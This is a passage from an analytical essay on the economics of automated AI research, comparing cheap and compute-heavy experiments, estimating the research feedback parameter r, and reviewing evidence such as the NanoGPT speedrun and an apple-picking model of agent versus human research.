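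In the fourth period, progress falls from 10% to 5%. People fear this pattern of a fast start and later slowdown from automated researchers, but here the laboratory has made no mistake. A slowdown after a laboratory runs out of ideas that take little compute to test therefore does not show streetlight bias.

The bias lowers long-run progress if the researchers never turn to ideas that take a lot of compute to test. Progress then stops at 30%, less than half of what the same compute could have achieved. For the first three periods, this laboratory's experiments look the same as those of the well-run one.

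In practice, cheap ideas would probably not run out all at once. An automated researcher can always think of another setting to adjust, but each new adjustment is less likely to help. The laboratory should switch to expensive ideas once the success rate of its cheap tests falls below the earlier break-even point of 1%. It can easily measure that rate, but it has to run some expensive tests to learn their yield.

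### If costly research improves later ideas

Now suppose each period spent on expensive tests raises the yield of all later tests, cheap and expensive, by 20%. For example, a large experiment might produce a better model to work with or show which small tests to trust.

| Period | Cheap first: gain | Cheap first: total | Costly first: gain | Costly first: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
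| 2 | 10% | 20% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 35% | 8.6% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 6% | 41% | 10.4% | 37.2% |
| 6 | 7.2% | 48.2% | 12.4% | 49.6% |
| 7 | 8.6% | 56.8% | 14.9% | 64.6% |
| 8 | 10.4% | 67.2% | 35.8% | 100.4% |
| 9 | 12.4% | 79.6% | 35.8% | 136.2% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 94.6% | 35.8% | 172.1% |

The totals come from these sums:

Cheap first: 30% + 5% × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2⁶) = 30% + 64.6% = 94.6%

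Costly first: 64.6% + 30% × 1.2⁷ = 64.6% + 107.5% = 172.1%

The costly ideas bring 64.6% in either order, so the whole difference comes from the cheap ideas, which are worth 3.6 times as much after seven periods of costly research. The result therefore depends on the assumption that costly research improves *cheap* ideas. If it improved only later costly ideas, both orders would bring 94.6%. With a smaller spillover of 5%, taking cheap ideas first would bring 71% and taking costly ideas first would bring 83%. If instead only cheap research had a 20% spillover, taking cheap ideas first would bring 97% and taking costly ideas first would bring 71%.

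The right choice also depends on how far ahead the laboratory plans. Over three periods, testing only cheap ideas brings 30%, while one period of costly tests followed by two of cheap ones brings 29%. Over four periods, the laboratory has time to use up its cheap ideas. It then gets 41% if it starts with one costly period and 35% if it leaves that period until last. A manager who judges results every three periods would therefore start with cheap ideas, which is best for those three periods but the wrong order for a laboratory that will run for ten.

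### Falling test costs and long sequences

Forethought expects experiments to need less compute as software improves, which is a reason to leave compute-heavy tests until later. Suppose again that the two kinds of idea are independent, and that each 1% improvement in software lets the laboratory run 1% more tests in the next period. If it starts with ideas that take little compute to test, it gains about 85% over ten periods. If it spends the first seven periods on compute-heavy ideas, it gains about 79%. The first order does better because early gains let the laboratory run more of the compute-heavy tests later. But this advantage is small compared with the effect of a 20% spillover from compute-heavy research. With both effects in the example, starting with compute-heavy ideas yields a gain of about 280%, compared with about 150% for the opposite order.

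Ideas that need a long sequence of experiments benefit from an early start. Suppose an expensive idea needs eight tests, each taking one period and 100 units of compute, and researchers need each result to design the next test. A laboratory that starts immediately has its answer after eight periods, leaving two of the ten to use it. One that waits until its cheap ideas run out starts in the fourth period and finishes in the eleventh. The early start takes only a tenth of the laboratory's compute, so after three periods the laboratory has gained 27% from cheap ideas instead of 30%.

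Better software can shorten a sequence too. Forethought points out that if training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could make its training runs three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to train larger models. But it can't recover the time it spent waiting to start. A sensible laboratory might therefore start long sequences early and postpone large tests that can run side by side.

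### How researchers estimate r

In the example, better software never makes the researchers more productive. The research feedback parameter, r, measures how strong that effect could be. To estimate it, researchers compare how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast cumulative research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

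When algorithmic performance and research effort have both grown steadily for a long time, r is roughly the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought uses this shortcut for its rough estimate of r for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 28 / 7 = 4. The number of American programmers is a poor measure of worldwide work on algorithms, and Forethought warns readers to treat the estimate with great caution.

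The estimate for image recognition is the closest to current AI research of Epoch AI's more careful estimates. Besides the estimates near 1 mentioned earlier, Epoch AI estimated r at 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem and at 1.6 for reinforcement learning, though the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs, not how much compute.

Forethought then makes three large adjustments. Prompting, fine-tuning and other improvements to finished models might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. These two adjustments give a best guess of 1 to 4 for recent research. The third lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. None of the three adjustments was measured, and together they affect the estimate more than the difference between r = 0.8 and r = 1.4 does.

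The reduction for fixed hardware depends partly on which ideas are left. Forethought puts r lower if progress needs large experiments, and higher if prompting and supporting software can improve AI a lot. Growing compute may also have replenished the easy ideas, because each new scale let researchers look for methods that nobody had been able to try there before. A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep searching the same scales, so its returns might fall faster than the historical record suggests.

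### When the mix of research changes

A single estimate of r also combines research on ideas that take little compute to test with research on ideas that take a lot. Automated researchers can change r by changing this mix, even if they are as good as the people they replace.

Suppose cheap and costly research improve different parts of AI software and their gains multiply. Doubling the cumulative effort on cheap ideas brings 0.5 doublings of efficiency, and doubling the effort on costly ideas brings 0.7. While people divide their effort equally, each doubling of the total brings 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Anyone who measured r at this stage would get 1.2 and expect research to speed up. Automated researchers then take over and work only on cheap ideas.

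| Total effort so far | Effort on cheap ideas | Effort on costly ideas | Efficiency doublings from the latest doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (people) | 100 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 300 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 800 | 700 | 100 | 0.61 |
| 1,600 | 1,500 | 100 | 0.55 |

The measured r drops below 1 immediately and approaches 0.5. Only part of this fall would necessarily be a mistake. If "effort" includes compute and the stock of chips is fixed, a company can't double its compute-heavy research by adding researchers. It would be making a mistake only if moving some of its existing compute to compute-heavy ideas would have done more good.

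The fall could also be hard to notice at first. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling took a month, software could still improve about 30-fold within a year at r = 0.7. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so software would improve eightfold in the first seven months but take another eight months to double again. After six months, managers could reasonably think their research strategy was very successful.

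Estimates of past progress suggest that the return on research can differ greatly with the size of the models that use the results. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Gundlach and colleagues' work implies that better pre-training algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. If research inputs tripled each year, the return on research was about 0.37 for small models (ln 1.5 / ln 3) and 0.83 at frontier scale (ln 2.5 / ln 3).

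### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which nine economists published in September 2026, asks whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or compute. In the economists' model, this happens if a product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return on research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

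The return on research is closely related to r. The economists set this return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. Models have gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and the economists assume that better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 1 / 6.5, or 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

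To estimate the actual gain, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers roughly no help at the earlier date. More recently, in a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff had estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The economists think four times is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

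The comparison is sensitive to its inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that all algorithmic improvements together have raised efficiency tenfold a year. With that figure and unchanged growth in inputs, the return on research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold, and inputs may now be growing much faster than the economists assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine call the calculation very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

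An acceleration could also be what the economists call a growth spurt. Suppose a system uses 50 units of compute on a process that AI can improve and 50 on one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it only to 50.5. Overall efficiency can't more than double until someone improves the other process.

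The economists expect AI to help most with work that takes little compute to check, such as making finished models run faster or getting better answers from them. They expect it to help less with architecture, where checking takes a lot of compute. Some of the easily checked work also has limited room for improvement. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

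### Whether cheap ideas are running out

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best record of how long it takes to run out of ideas that need little compute to test. It is the public contest whose leading entry was far ahead of Si and colleagues' automated search. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of error on eight chips as quickly as they can. A full run took 45 minutes at the start and now takes less than two, so testing any idea in the contest takes little compute.

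METR (2026) classified all 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, with help from Claude Code. The records together made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas, such as changing a setting or adopting a new software library, accounted for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas for a further factor of about 1.5. The contestants seem to have used up many of the techniques already available elsewhere. Only one of the first 20 records was a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. But the contestants kept finding improvements, and some of the late ones were among the most original.

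In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. That figure seems to have stayed about the same since January 2025, although the evidence includes an AI model's speculative guesses about how long each contribution took. If r were constant, each extra 1% should have become harder to find, and METR found the stability somewhat surprising.

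Faster tests may be part of the explanation. Contestants can now run about 31 times as many full tests in the same chip time as when the contest began, so they can look for rarer improvements. They can also keep borrowing ideas from outside the contest. The contest is therefore good evidence that researchers with a fixed number of chips can go years without running out of ideas that need little compute to test, but it is weaker evidence about a company that has to come up with its own new ideas. The contest also covers only very small models.

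AI agents reached their limits sooner. METR started six runs from the contest's position in March 2026 and estimated the budget at which people and the agent would have achieved the same amount. The estimates ranged from nothing to about $3,000, even though METR had spent more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant ones early and then slowed. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks that its set-up encouraged wasteful testing, but that a more efficient one probably wouldn't have improved the agents' best results much.

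Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing ideas to apples on a tree. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the low apples, while people pick slowly and can reach them all. Their equation for the share still on the tree is:

Apples left = λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are how fast each finds apples. Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them five times as fast as people (λ = 0.5, h = 0.1, a = 0.5).

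| Amount spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 46% | 39% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |
| 20 | 50% | 86% |

The best plan is to use agents first and then switch to people. With these numbers, a company should switch after spending about 2.8 on agents, when they have picked three quarters of the apples they can reach. It should therefore switch before the easy ideas run out, because the last few take too long to find.

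An apple's height represents how hard the idea is for an agent, which is not the same as how much compute the idea takes to test, though the two overlap in pre-training. Cunningham and Shetty think agents will find progress there relatively hard, arguably because testing whether a change works at scale takes a long and expensive experiment. Their model also shows a weakness of summarising research with one number. Two laboratories could have equally efficient software, but one might have only high apples left while the other has some at every height. Agents could still help the second laboratory a great deal, but not the first.

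If the main problem is that agents can't come up with harder ideas, better agents would solve it, and the supply of ideas would jump with each new model. If the problem is the compute needed for tests, a more capable agent would have to predict the result or design a test that needs less compute.

### Whether costly advances open up cheap ones

Cunningham and Shetty note that each human discovery allows agents to make more discoveries, but they leave this effect out of their model. The case for doing compute-heavy research first depends on a similar effect.

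Large training runs have made possible many good ideas that take little compute to test. The clearest examples are improvements to models that are already trained. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such improvement often raised a particular ability as much as using five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using 100 times. Prompting methods, such as asking a model to think step by step, take very little compute to test, but they are useful only once someone has trained a capable model.

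The vision transformer and DeepSeek-R1 were both large experiments that led to useful small ones. NanoGPT contestants also benefited from research outside the contest. One of their later inventions combined a 2017 technique with ideas from Engram, a DeepSeek project.

Not all of these examples favour new ideas that take a lot of compute to test over those that take little. As long as its stock of chips kept growing, a laboratory might get many of the same benefits by training larger models with familiar methods, while using its experiment compute for small tests.

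Small experiments can also improve large ones. The NanoGPT contest produced Muon, a new optimizer that cut the contest's training time by 21%. Developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. A company that had put off small experiments until after its large ones might have run the large ones without Muon. The best order therefore depends on which kind of experiment helps the other more, and nobody seems to have measured either effect.
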